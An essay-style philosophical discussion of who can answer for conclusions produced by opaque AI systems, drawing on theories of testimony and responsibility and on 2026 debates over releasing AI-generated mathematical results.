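Duede's contrast between telescopes and networks is sound but perhaps less damaging than it looks. Users can establish by trial where a telescope works well, and the laws of optics will not change. A trained network with fixed settings will not change either, but a new input, such as a new protein, may differ from the tested ones in an important way that nobody has thought of. Tests like CASP can support a new prediction to the extent that the new case resembles those already tested, but it is hard to be sure which resemblances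 matter without understanding the network. Duede hopes researchers can learn more by experimenting on the models themselves, although the existing techniques are not yet robust.

### Treating AI as an expert

Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, is more optimistic about the comparison with human experts. Patients do not understand their doctors' reasoning, but a system of training and licensing, more than any faith in the doctor's goodness, makes it sensible to defer. Ross suggests that similar institutions could certify opaque AI systems. They would also have to withdraw certification from systems that proved unfit, as a medical board can revoke a doctor's licence.

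Adapting Hardwig's account of when laypeople should defer to experts, Ross proposes that opaque AI should be used for high-stakes tasks only if three conditions hold: neither people nor transparent models have done the task on the required scale, transparent models could not realistically do it, and nobody can satisfactorily explain the opaque model in the time available. The benefits must also outweigh the downsides of possible failure and of not doing the task at all. Ross thinks many existing uses of opaque AI might fail these conditions.

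A doctor's reasoning is opaque to patients but not to other doctors. A medical board can ask a candidate to explain a diagnosis and judge the explanation. A board that certified an essentially opaque system would be in the patient's position. It could still test the system on questions with known answers, which is more or less what CASP does, but this is only part of what a medical board does.

Ross also admits that people learned which credentials to trust through long experience with them, and that AI's history is short and mixed. Ross tentatively suggests measuring a network's history in epochs, or passes through its training data, instead. This does not seem promising, because repeated passes through the same data do not give a network a track record on real cases.

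### What carries over from human experts?

Several things that make human experts worth relying on have a counterpart in AI, but each has a limitation:

- *Records.* Developers can keep the trained network, the input and the software, and rerun them exactly, which nobody can do with a human researcher's thought process. This lets outsiders confirm that the system did produce the result. It does not give them what a good laboratory notebook gives another expert, namely a line of reasoning to criticise.
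- *Testing.* This carries over best, and may even work better for AI. Few human experts would agree to an examination with 3,144 questions. The results apply only to the kind of question in the test, whereas an examiner can ask a human candidate how they would approach an unfamiliar case and judge the answer.
- *Replication.* Running the same model again will usually repeat its mistakes. Ross recommends comparing independent models with different designs and different training data, but is unsure whether enough of them exist. Such a comparison is least useful when one system is far ahead, as AlphaFold2 was in 2020. A weaker model's disagreement would then have said little about which of the two was wrong. An experiment on the protein would be a much better check.

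Other safeguards depend on features of people that existing AI systems either lack or cannot be assumed to have:

- *Sanctions.* A certifier can withdraw a bad model, which protects users, but AlphaFold2 will not take more care for fear of losing its licence. Sanctions can still influence the developers, and the people who tested the system or signed for its results. This may not be a great loss, given Hardwig's doubts about how well sanctions work on scientists.
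- *Sincerity.* A sincere expert admits to being unsure. AlphaFold2 attaches a confidence score to each part of a prediction, and tests can show how accurate the scores are, so part of this function survives without any sincerity. It is riskier to take a system's explanation of its own output at face value, because the explanation may be plausible without describing what actually happened. The developers' sincerity matters as well, particularly about what was in the training data.
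- *A stake in the outcome.* An engineer who will have to drive over the bridge has a reason to look again at a calculation that seems slightly odd. A prediction program has no such reason, so somebody else has to decide which results deserve a second look. On the other hand, a program has no career to advance by finding that a drug works. The company that built it may have a great deal to gain, and a signatory should look at its interests much as Goldman's novice would look at an expert's.

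## Can a body answer for a conclusion it cannot check?

Suppose a geological survey publishes an AI system's estimate that a town has a 2% chance of very strong shaking in the next 50 years. Nobody at the survey can check the figure, and it will be decades before earthquake records can test it. An engineer uses it to design the town's hospital. If a town councillor asks why the hospital does not need a stronger frame, somebody should be able to answer. If the AI system cannot be responsible for its work, as Koskinen argues, the survey is the obvious candidate, but it is unclear what the survey can answer for.

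### Three kinds of responsibility

Shoemaker (2011), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, argued that ordinary moral practice contains three kinds of responsibility:

- *Attributability.* An attitude or action reflects what somebody is like. Shoemaker's example is a mother who still cares about her son after he becomes a serial killer. Her caring reflects on her, although it may be pointless to ask her to justify it.
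- *Answerability.* It makes sense to ask somebody for their reasons, because what they did or thought depended on their judgement.
- *Accountability.* Somebody has broken a demand that other people were entitled to make, and those people may resent it or impose a sanction.

A signature can invoke all three. If the survey signs carelessly, that reflects on its character as an institution. The councillor can ask for its reasons. If it told engineers that its staff had reviewed the estimate when they had not, the engineers have a grievance. Accountability in this sense is narrower than liability, since an insurer can be liable for a cracked bridge without having failed to meet any demand.

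Smith (2012), in a reply also titled *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, argues that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. On her view, attributability alone is not responsibility, and accountability is answerability where someone has violated an obligation. People are responsible for whatever others could in principle ask them to justify, which includes their beliefs but not their height.

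A signatory does not have to choose between the two views, because on either one the survey is open to questions about an estimate it has endorsed. But Smith requires only that the question make sense, not that there be a good reply. Someone with no good reasons for a belief is still answerable for it in her sense, which is why others can criticise them. Being open to the councillor's question is therefore easier than being able to answer it, and readers want both from a signatory.

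### Where a challenge stops

Moran (2005), in *Getting Told and Being Believed*, argued that telling someone something gives them a reason to believe it that differs in kind from ordinary evidence, because the speaker openly assumes responsibility for its truth. This assurance view of testimony fits vouching well. Nickel, in *Assurance views of testimony*, explains that many versions of the view separate assurances from mere assertions. An assurance is supposed to settle the question, at least for the time being, whereas a student's exam answer is an assertion that nobody is supposed to rely on.

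The philosopher Benjamin McMyler developed the view by arguing that an assurance gives the hearer a right to refer challenges back to the speaker. In Nickel's example, Frost tells a friend that Shakespeare's diaries are not in the library. If Macy doubts this, the friend can cite Frost instead of searching the shelves, and Macy can then ask Frost for reasons. If Frost heard it from somebody else, he may in turn refer Macy to that person.

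One exception matters a great deal for AI. McMyler (2012), in *Responsibility for Testimonial Belief*, notes that a hearer may treat a speaker as a mere "truth-gauge", using what the speaker says as one would use a thermometer reading. Such a hearer cannot refer a challenge back to the speaker, and must either answer it or give up the belief.

In the hospital case, the engineer took the estimate on the survey's word and so can refer the councillor to the survey. If a seismologist had vouched for the estimate, the survey could refer the councillor to the seismologist. But an AI system takes on no obligation to anyone by printing a number. *No One to Blame* (2026) argues that AI systems have no concept of punishment and cannot learn from sanctions, and that better engineering will not change this. That may be too strong, since developers already retrain models on their mistakes, but retraining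 does not make a model owe the councillor an explanation. The survey is using the system as a truth-gauge, so under McMyler's rule it cannot pass the challenge on. It must show that the gauge is a good one or stop asserting the estimate.

The survey could put the councillor's question to a language model and get a fluent reply. Staff who can assess the argument in that reply may adopt it, but they are then answering for themselves. If they cannot assess it, they have only more AI output, which does not independently confirm the original finding.

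The developer might also be answerable for the estimate. If the company publicly vouches for it, the survey can refer the councillor to the company, which then answers the challenge in the survey's place. But a company that licenses its software without promising anything about particular estimates has given the survey no assurance to pass on.

A right to refer a challenge does not guarantee that anybody can meet it. Hinchman, in *Testimony, Trust, and Authority*, a review of McMyler's 2011 book of that title, points out that speakers often cannot meet a challenge, yet are still obliged to. Hinchman's more serious complaint is that a speaker's acceptance of responsibility does not by itself make a claim more likely to be true, so McMyler has to add that the speaker must be competent and reliable. That condition then seems to be all that makes the claim believable.

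The complaint seems right about signatures. The survey's willingness to take questions gives the engineer no reason to believe the 2% figure unless the estimates it signs are usually good. Nickel describes how that willingness might lead to better estimates, since speakers who expect others to hold them to what they say will try to say only what they can justify. The survey cannot take more care over a calculation it is unable to check, but it can choose more carefully which systems it uses and for what.

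The second part of that is a real contribution, as another of Nickel's examples suggests. Henrik wants to know whether some leftovers are still edible. If Serena tells him they are, she can take account of his needs, such as a recent bout of food poisoning. If he instead read her belief off a brain-wave detector, he would not know whether her standards were strict enough for him. A body that passes on raw AI output leaves its readers with a similar problem. The same shaking estimate might be good enough for an insurer who covers 10,000 houses, because errors in both directions may partly cancel out, but too rough for a single hospital. The survey can judge what hospital engineers need even if it cannot recalculate the estimate.

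### When a body asserts what no member believes

The councillor asks the survey, but an organisation can answer only through its people. So it matters whether what a body asserts has to match anything its members think.

A group can reach a conclusion that none of its members accepts. Suppose three doctors sit on a panel that will recommend a drug if it works, it is safe and the trial data are genuine. They vote on each point separately, and each doctor doubts a different one. Every point passes by two votes to one, so the panel recommends the drug, although all three doctors think it should not.

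The philosopher Deborah Tollefsen has argued that groups can give testimony in their own right. Jennifer Lackey holds that a group typically asserts things through an authorized spokesperson, and that it can assert something no individual member asserts. The group is then responsible for the assertion. On this account, the survey can assert an estimate that nobody on its staff believes or could justify.

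But a body may be able to assert a conclusion without being able to defend it. The drug panel is in a fairly good position, because each of the three points has two doctors who accept it and can explain why. The panel's overall recommendation is odd, but a critic can examine every part of it. At the survey, perhaps nobody can defend any step between the data and the 2%.

Lackey also writes about groups that lie and groups that "bullshit", which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defines as speaking without caring whether what one says is true. A survey that published whatever its software produced, without caring whether it was accurate, would be bullshitting. It is more likely to bluff. A survey bluffs when it believes the estimate, perhaps reasonably, but signs it in a way that leads readers to think its staff could defend the figure, knowing that they could not. Even if the estimate is correct,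 this misleads readers about the basis for the signature. The survey could avoid bluffing by saying that the figure comes from an AI system, that its staff could not check it, and why they relied on it anyway.

### Can a body simply take responsibility?

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". As *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) summarises it, manufacturers are normally responsible for defects in their products, but they cannot foresee or control everything an autonomous algorithm will do. On this argument, society must either ban such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) distinguishes fatalists, who think the gap cannot be closed, from deflationists, who think existing institutions can absorb the remaining uncertainty.

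Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed that a senior military commander could close the gap by accepting blame and punishment in advance for whatever autonomous weapons do. Maximilian Kiener objects that blame requires fault, so accepting it in advance cannot make blame appropriate when the commander did nothing wrong, and adds nothing when the commander was at fault.

Kiener himself proposes that people can choose to take on *answerability*, an obligation to explain what happened, apologise and follow up with those who were harmed. He compares this to promising, which also creates an obligation by choice and is valuable because it gives other people a claim on the promiser. Only people who had some part in developing or using the system can take on this obligation. A stranger who claimed responsibility would have little to explain, and the victims might find it insulting.

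Signing for an AI finding looks much like this. The obvious objection is that responsibility cannot come out of the blue, and Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, replies that it usually does not have to. He argues that people are already answerable for a harm, whether or not they were at fault, if they meet two conditions:

- they caused the harm or contributed to it;
- they had an obligation to guard against that type of harm.

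Kiener's main example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A lorry driver who has taken every precaution runs over a child. The driver is not to blame, but it would be callous to tell the parents that the accident had nothing to do with him. He owes them an account of what he did. Kiener supports this with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner, that a reason someone fails to satisfy still gives them reason to do the next best thing. For example, a parent who cannot take the children to the beach today should take them tomorrow or at least apologise. Shoemaker, by contrast, thinks the driver is not answerable, because the accident does not reflect any judgement the driver made.

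If Kiener is right, the usual problem with AI is that too many people are answerable. A self-driving car crash may have depended on programmers, testers, regulators and the owner, who chose the tyres. Questioning all of them is impractical, and picking out a few would be arbitrary. Someone who takes responsibility helps by giving others permission to question them. A signature is useful in this way. If the hospital's frame fails, the town can question the signatory instead of having to work out which of 50 programmers to ask.

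Taking responsibility for the estimate does not mean the survey can answer for it. A critic could say that the survey only becomes liable, because accepting an obligation to give reasons does not supply any. If the survey cannot support the 2% figure, readers have gained only an organization they can complain to and perhaps sue.

Kiener would reply that answering is more than paying. Strict liability in law makes defendants pay however careful they were, whereas under strict answerability the parents are asking about the driver's care, and evidence of it can spare him from blame. However, Kiener also says that an answer can be short, and that it may be enough for the driver to say he did his best and the failure was beyond his control. That might be all a driver can offer, but it would not satisfy an engineer who has to decide whether to use the survey's next estimate.

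So the objection is partly right. Kiener's theory is about harm and conduct, but the councillor is asking about a claim. Taking responsibility can make the survey answerable for choosing an AI system and publishing its output, but it cannot make the survey able to defend the number.

### The nearest human

The wrong person may also be held responsible. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. She warned that the human nearest to an automated system may absorb the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her cases is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, after which much of the blame fell on pilots who had suddenly had to take over from the autopilot.

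*Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites research suggesting that human operators take a disproportionate share of the blame on themselves when a human-AI team fails, but spread the credit across the team when it succeeds. *No One to Blame* describes "nominal responsibility", where someone is responsible on paper but has no authority to intervene.

At the survey, this person might be a duty seismologist who has ten minutes to approve each estimate and no power to stop publication. With the seismologist's name on the estimate, the public would have somebody to blame but no better reason to believe it. An organisation can be in the same position, for example if the law requires the survey to publish a contractor's figures under its own name.

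### A test of answerability

A body is genuinely answerable, and not merely available for blame, to the extent that it meets five conditions:

1. *It can state its grounds for relying on the AI.* The challenge stops at the body, so it needs something to say when the challenge arrives.
2. *It can respond to specific challenges.* If the councillor asks whether the estimate includes a fault that geologists discovered last year, it is no answer to say that the system is generally accurate.
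3. *It can withhold its signature.* Otherwise its responsibility is nominal.
4. *It can find and correct errors.* This is Gardner's next best thing. It is also what readers need most after a mistake, because they may be about to rely on other findings from the same system.
5. *It loses something if the finding is wrong.* The loss might be money, reputation or its official role. This gives it a reason to take the other four seriously.

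Only the fifth condition concerns liability, and it is the easiest to meet, at least for a body with money or a reputation to lose. Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, observes that debates about AI concentrate on who did something and who is liable, and to some extent on the duty to justify it, but pay less attention to another aspect of responsibility, the duty of care for a task. The third and fourth conditions are mostly about this duty, since they cover what a body does before it signs and after something goes wrong.

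Suppose first that the survey has no access to the AI system. A company sends it a list of estimates, and survey staff cannot run the model, see the training data or learn which inputs it used. They can state some grounds, such as the company's published test results, but they are largely repeating what the company told them. They can only forward the question about the new fault to the company, and if the company replies under its own name, the town gets the company's answer rather than the survey's. The survey can withhold its signature from the whole list, but it has no good way to accept 390 estimates and reject ten. It might spot an absurd figure, or notice years later that too many supposedly quiet towns have had earthquakes. It could then withdraw the estimates but not correct them. If it also has a compensation fund, it meets the fifth condition in full but the first four only weakly,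 so its signature is close to insurance.

Now suppose the survey has full access to the trained model, the data and the records, and has staff who know how to use them. It can explain which tests it ran and how they turned out. When the councillor asks about the new fault, staff can add it to the input and run the model again. If the estimate rises from 2% to 6%, the councillor has a proper answer and the survey has found an error, which it can correct and look for in neighbouring towns. The survey can also withhold estimates for places unlike any on which it tested the system.

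Even so, the staff may be unable to answer some questions. If the councillor asks why the fault makes so much difference, they may know only that the model's output changed when they added the fault. They can try other changes, such as moving the fault or making it shorter, and describe the pattern. If the model is essentially opaque, they may never be able to explain that pattern in terms of rock and stress.

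Access to the AI matters less when people can check a finding without it, as Valsorda did with the NIST seeds. The survey cannot check its finding this way, so it depends on what it can learn about the system.

### Answering for the finding or for relying on it

Even with full access, the survey may be able to answer one kind of question but not another. It *answers for the finding* if it can give reasons about the town's earthquakes, for example that the nearest fault moves slowly and last ruptured 300 years ago. It *answers for relying on the finding* if it can give reasons to think that the AI system, used in this way, produces good estimates. Peters's weaker sense of taking responsibility, which requires control of a system but not full understanding of it, concerns answering for relying on the finding.

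If a system is usually right about towns like this one, that is evidence that it is right about this town, much as Almassi held that an expert's word is evidence for a novice. Relying on the system can therefore be reasonable. But the evidence is the same for every similar estimate. Suppose that the survey signs 400 estimates and 20 are badly wrong. If the survey can cite only the system's general accuracy, it will defend those 20 in the same words as the other 380. It cannot tell the councillor whether the hospital is in one of the 20 towns, though a seismologist who had studied the local fault might be able to.

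Somebody judging the survey afterwards may also reach different verdicts on the finding and on the decision to rely on the system. If the survey tested the system thoroughly and the estimate was still wrong, it can defend its decision while admitting that the finding was false. Like the lorry driver, it would still owe people an account and a correction. If the survey chose the system because of an impressive sales demonstration and the estimate happened to be right, the finding stands, but the decision was indefensible and the engineer was lucky.

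To vouch for a finding is to tell others that they may rely on it, so answering for that reliance can be enough. If the survey says that engineers may use the figure when they design hospitals, evidence about the system is the right kind to offer, provided it is strong enough for that purpose. But if the survey states flatly that the chance of strong shaking is 2%, readers will reasonably expect it to know something about the ground.

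Hardwig might not be satisfied, because this chain of reliance ends with people who have evidence only about the source. The survey could at least tell the councillor that it does not know why the figure is 2% and not 5%, and then explain why it would be willing to use the figure for its own offices.

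## Must somebody understand a result before anyone can answer for it?

Traditionally, mathematicians were not supposed to publish a theorem if they could say only that it came from a good source, and not why it is true. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) describes the norm that a paper's authors should understand its argument, have verified for themselves that it is correct, and take full responsibility for the content.

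AGMAI, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, has nine members. It began with an approach from OpenAI, but Hairer (2026) explains in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that its members are unpaid and independent of every AI company. On 21 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that an internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. AGMAI's first, urgent job was to advise on how a company should release such results. It asked mathematicians, received over 600 replies, and published its recommendations on 29 September.

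It reports that a "clear plurality" of respondents supported them. A plurality can be less than half, and people decided for themselves whether to reply, so this is weak evidence of what the whole profession thinks. The recommendations treat two cases separately:

- *Somebody understands the paper.* A mathematician who fully understands the content should follow the usual norms, which means posting a preprint, submitting it to a journal and giving talks about it.
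- *Nobody understands the paper yet.* The laboratory should write the result up in the normal style, credit earlier work, disclose how the model produced it, and put it in a repository that no AI company controls. As far as possible it should also supply a machine-checked proof. It must then take responsibility for ensuring that human understanding follows, and help to pay for it. Existing non-profit institutions should decide who gets the money.

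The rule for papers nobody understands is a large concession, because it lets results circulate without anyone who meets the traditional norm. The laboratory's responsibility for future understanding also differs from an author's responsibility for correctness. AGMAI made the concession reluctantly, and began by asking companies to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models. When OpenAI released its manuscripts a week later, the Association for Human Mathematics (AHM, 2026) accused the company of ignoring that central premise.

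### What authorship rules ask for

Other rules are firmer about who is responsible than about what that person must understand. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed and more than 2,600 people signed, holds that responsibility for correctness remains "exclusively with the human authors". It does not require them to understand every automated argument. It suggests that professional bodies might require human descriptions of the central arguments, along with formal verification where appropriate or outside review before submission.

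Medical journals have a more detailed standard. ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, requires every author to meet four criteria:

- a substantial contribution to the design of the work or to its data;
- drafting the paper or reviewing it critically;
- approval of the final version;
- agreement to be accountable for all aspects of the work, in ensuring that somebody properly investigates and resolves questions about its accuracy or integrity.

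The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) excludes chatbots from authorship because they cannot be responsible for the work. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) gives the same reason, and the American Mathematical Society's *Use of Artificial Intelligence* adopts COPE's statement.

Levy (2024), in *Responsibility is not required for authorship*, thinks COPE must mean answerability, and agrees that AI systems cannot be answerable for a paper. But many human co-authors cannot be answerable either, for the reasons Kukla gives about large medical trials. If ICMJE's fourth criterion requires each author to be able to defend the whole paper, a great many published authors fail it. If it requires only the ability to get questions investigated, a research coordinator who took no part in the research could pass, and Levy considers that too weak a standard for authors.

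The weaker reading is nevertheless close to what a signing body can often offer. A geological survey that cannot answer a question can still promise to have it investigated. The promise has value only if somebody can carry out the investigation.

Whether somebody must understand a result before anyone can answer for it depends on why people want that understanding. Mathematicians give at least three reasons, which support different rules: understanding catches errors, lets authors answer questions, and is the aim of research.

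### Does understanding catch errors?

Understanding a proof can help a referee find its errors. In *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, a history of how mathematicians have accepted proofs, Fukui (2026) recalls that Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993 and that questions from a referee, Nick Katz, exposed a gap. Wiles and Richard Taylor repaired it a year later. Katz could hardly have asked those questions without following the argument closely.

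Errors are easier to miss when nobody reads closely. Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, describes reviewing 42 submissions to a leading conference on algorithms, of which at least 12 were poor papers that relied heavily on AI. One had won good scores from experts who read the polished opening pages and did not notice that the later proofs were empty. Another submission came from people who admitted that they had never read it. They were testing whether a machine-written paper could get past the referees.

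But people who understand an argument can still be wrong about it. Years after publishing an important paper, the mathematician Vladimir Voevodsky discovered that a key lemma in it was false. According to Fukui, such errors went unnoticed because nobody checks a trusted author's hard technical arguments in detail. Machine checking sometimes finds errors that expert readers missed. In *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP*=RE*, Lu, Deng and colleagues (2026) had AI agents translate a published proof in quantum complexity theory into Lean. The theorem held, but the work corrected some of the proof's conditions and intermediate error bounds.

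Fukui's own failed proof shows how the two kinds of check can work together. Fukui, a psychiatrist, had written a 60-page argument that no 3 × 3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers. A reviewer thought it was very unlikely to be right but could not find the error, and suggested formalising it. Most of the argument could be formalised in Lean. For the last step, Fukui had to write down exactly what the argument needed, which was that certain expressions never take square values. The manuscript had shown only that they were not squares as polynomials, which is weaker. For example, *t*² + 1 is not the square of any polynomial, but it equals 1, a square number, when *t* = 0. Using Lean forced Fukui to state the missing claim, but Fukui still had to notice, without Lean pointing it out, that the manuscript did not prove it.

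So if the only purpose of understanding is to catch errors, it is one check among several, and a body can reasonably substitute another that works as well or better. The exception is that somebody has to understand what the finding *claims*. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, use Euler's formula as an example. For a solid with *V* corners, *E* edges and *F* flat faces, it states that

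$$V - E + F = 2.$$

According to Euler's formula, the number of corners of a solid, minus its edges, plus its faces, is 2. This is true of a cube, but a solid shaped like a picture frame gives 0, and a cube with a hollow inside gives 4. Euler had no precise definition that excluded such shapes, and mathematicians took another century to produce one. A reader could check every line of a proof and still not know whether "solid" was meant to include picture frames.

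### The proof that nobody could read through

The argument about whether mathematicians can accept a proof they cannot survey began well before modern AI. In outline, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken's 1976 proof of the four-colour theorem supposes that some maps need five colours and considers the smallest of them. Appel and Haken showed that this map would have to contain at least one arrangement of countries from a finite list. They then used a computer to confirm, for every arrangement on the list, that a map containing it can be coloured with four colours as long as all smaller maps can. The smallest map needing five colours could therefore be coloured with four, which is a contradiction, so no such map exists.

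The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that accepting the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem let an empirical element into mathematics. Traditionally, a mathematician could go through a proof and see that the conclusion followed. Nobody could do that for the computer's part, so belief in it had to rest on evidence that the program was right and the machine had run properly. Physicists have the same sort of evidence for trusting a detector.

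Tymoczko seems right about the four-colour theorem, but computers did not introduce the problem. Fukui's history includes the classification of the finite simple groups, the building blocks of the mathematics of symmetry. The proof fills hundreds of articles by about a hundred authors, and no referee read all of it. In 1983 mathematicians announced that it was complete, but one case remained open until 2004, when two of them settled it in more than 1,200 pages. Anyone who cited the classification in the meantime was relying on evidence about other people. That evidence was also empirical, and it made the proof look slightly more complete than it was.

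People also understood more of the four-colour proof than the word "unsurveyable" suggests. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) points out that the computer was following a human strategy. Appel and Haken could explain what it was checking and why those checks would be enough. An AI system may produce both the strategy and the details, leaving nobody able to explain either.

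### Proof as a social process

Also in 1979, Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians become confident in a theorem through a social process rather than a formal derivation. People read the proof, doubt it, simplify it, teach it and use it elsewhere. The three concluded that formal verification could never do for computer programs what this process does for mathematics.

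DeMillo and Lipton restated the argument in November 2026, after OpenAI's release. They write that "correctness is not comprehension". A machine-checked proof that people cannot read conveys one bit of information, verified or not verified, and in their view it "fails to function as a proof at all".

The part of this argument about confidence is weaker than the part about comprehension. The social process let Voevodsky's errors stand for years, whereas experts certified a Lean-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a day, before anybody had written out a complete version for human readers. DeMillo and Lipton answer, correctly, that proof checkers have bugs too, but that is a reason to test the checkers. They also accept that machine verification, public examination and later use all offer "different grounds for rational inference". Those grounds are enough for a body that promises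 only that a theorem is true.

They are more convincing when they say that official approval cannot replace persuasion. In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki posted a long proof of the *abc* conjecture, a famous problem in number theory. Two leading mathematicians, Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, reported a gap in 2018 that they thought no small change could repair. Mochizuki disagreed, and in 2021 his own institute's journal published the proof after a special committee handled it without him. Most experts still do not accept it. The journal's approval did little to persuade readers who had a specific objection and had not received a satisfactory answer.

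### Understanding and the ability to answer

DeMillo and Lipton propose a test that any AI company could take. The company would choose one theorem, submit an abstract to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society, and send somebody to explain the result, defend its definitions and take questions from the audience. The society accepts all reasonable abstracts, so a place on the programme does not certify the result, and the speaker would have to convince the audience that it is correct.

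Taking questions after a talk is a good test of answerability because the speaker cannot prepare for every question. A speaker who does not understand a machine-checked proof could still tell the audience exactly what the theorem states, which assumptions it uses, and who ran the checks. If somebody doubted line 40,000, the speaker could show how it follows from earlier lines. But the speaker could not say what the main idea is, why the proof fails without a certain assumption, or whether the method would work on a related problem.

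Koskinen worried that opaque systems may offer no justification for other people to examine. A machine-checked proof provides a public justification, but it may be too long for anyone to take in. A body that signed for the theorem could answer a challenge to any single step and still be unable to give what a mathematician would recognise as an explanation.

The need to answer questions therefore supports a rule that somebody must understand the result, but only for some signatures. A body that presents itself as able to explain a theorem needs somebody who understands it, while one that says only that others may rely on the theorem needs people who understand the statement, the checks and the limits of the checks. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, Idrissi (2026) takes the stricter line as an author. He is happy for an AI system to suggest the key idea of a proof but will not sign an argument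 just because it sounds convincing, and notes that polished writing can make a gap harder to see.

### Is understanding the point of research?

For many mathematicians, this matters more than either of the other reasons. William Thurston argued in 1994 that mathematicians' real product is human understanding. Idrissi imagines that if an AI system settled a question that had bothered him for years, he would want to know the answer but would not regard the work as "done" until he understood what made it true. Juhász (2026), in *AI and Mathematics*, also values understanding, but describes the goal as enlarging public knowledge and understanding, whether people or AI systems make the discoveries.

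Knowing that an unreadable proof exists is sometimes quite useful, though DeMillo and Lipton ask what earthly use it is. One fast test for prime numbers is guaranteed to work only if the generalized Riemann hypothesis is true. The Lean-checked proof covers the version of the hypothesis that the test needs, so programmers now have that guarantee, even though the mathematician who released the proof had not yet mastered the surrounding mathematics. DeMillo and Lipton observe that results of the form "if the hypothesis is true, then ..." were already valid, but a programmer needs to know that the condition holds.

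Fukui calls the gap between knowing that a theorem is true and understanding why an "understanding debt". People need to close this gap because only someone who understands a method can apply it to the next problem. This is a good reason for a mathematical society to fund explanations, or to withhold a prize until one exists. But it is a weak reason to refuse to vouch for the theorem, because the gap shows that the work is incomplete, not that the result is doubtful.

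### Can science know what no scientist understands?

Outside mathematics there is usually no proof to fall back on. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* sets out the case for the view Zakharova takes of AlphaFold, which has now predicted more than 200 million protein structures. It presents three claims that are each plausible but cannot all be true if the principle behind those predictions is hidden inside the network:

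1. AlphaFold can produce scientific knowledge.
2. An untested prediction is not scientific knowledge unless it follows from a theory, law or mechanism that is itself scientific knowledge.
3. Scientific knowledge cannot be *strongly opaque*, meaning that no human knows it or has any way of getting at it.

The argument for the second claim is that a good record is not enough. Astronomers know that Halley's comet will return in 2061 because they have a theory of its orbit. Somebody who knows that one lottery ticket in a million wins does not know from that alone that their own ticket will lose. And nobody would give a Nobel Prize to a guru who was merely good at predicting which discoveries would deserve one. The paper accepts the first two claims and rejects the third, so it concludes that the hidden principle of protein folding is part of scientific knowledge.

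To support this it turns to the philosopher Alexander Bird, who holds that scientific knowledge belongs to a community and need not be in any member's mind. On Bird's account, something counts as knowledge if it meets three conditions:

- it consists of statements that could be true or false;
- the community has mechanisms, such as peer review, that make its outputs more likely to be true;
- those outputs feed into further research or decisions.

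A textbook on a library shelf can meet all three conditions even when nobody is thinking about its contents. The paper argues that AlphaFold meets them too, because researchers test its accuracy and use the structures it predicts to design drugs.

The obvious difference is that somebody can consult the textbook. Bird does not make access part of the definition of knowledge, but calls it the main way knowledge plays its social role. The paper replies that access has mattered only because humans have so far done most of the work of science. That may be right about knowledge, but it does not help with answerability. When someone asks for the reason behind a predicted structure, nobody can retrieve the principle the way a librarian can fetch a book.

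The defence also assumes that AlphaFold has found a real principle of folding. The paper acknowledges that the network might instead use shortcuts that happen to work, but sets the question aside. If it does use shortcuts, its untested predictions are not knowledge under the second claim, and the network's opacity makes it hard to tell whether it does. A body that signed a structure as "known to science" on these grounds would be vouching for a claim it could not establish.

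It would be simpler to relax the second claim, so that a prediction could also count as knowledge if a well-tested method derived it from enough data. The paper objects that this shows only that AlphaFold is reliable. That may disappoint somebody who wants a theory of scientific knowledge, but a body that tells chemists they may rely on a structure needs evidence of reliability, and can leave the word "knowledge" out of its statement.

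### Whose understanding, and when?

Where understanding does matter, it need not all be in one person's head. Levy sets out three ways to reform authorship:

- Journals could drop responsibility as a condition, in which case some AI systems might already qualify as authors.
- They could enforce it strictly and give other contributors a lesser title, but then some large studies would have no author at all.
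- They could ask each author to answer only for their own contribution.

Having each person answer for their own part is closest to what scientists already do, and it still excludes AI systems. But it leaves nobody to answer for how the parts fit together, as in the heart trial with 60 hospitals. If an AI system did one of the parts, nobody may be able to answer for that part either. ICMJE asks more of authors who publish as a group, who should all be able to take public responsibility for the work and have full confidence in what the others did.

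*Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) expects mathematicians to divide their work more sharply, with some using AI to prove results and others interpreting them, while everyone stays broadly familiar with the whole process. That familiarity matters because an organization can rely on understanding spread across ten people if at least one of them knows what each part contributes and whom to ask about it.

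Understanding can also come after publication. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture, a century-old problem about three-dimensional shapes, in 2002 and 2003 and never sent it to a journal. Other mathematicians spent years writing long accounts that checked his arguments and filled in the details. But Perelman understood his own proof, while AGMAI's rule covers results that nobody understands at first. Those results will be explained only if other people take up the work.

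AGMAI's request for funding had some effect. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026) reports a $15 million effort by OpenAI, Anthropic and the Simons Foundation, a research charity. Divided evenly among the 719 manuscripts in OpenAI's repository, that is about $21,000 each, or perhaps a few months of a junior researcher's pay. This would cover a careful reading of most of them, but it might not be enough to turn the hardest ones into something other mathematicians can use. Fukui also notes that the profession gives little credit for explaining somebody else's proof.

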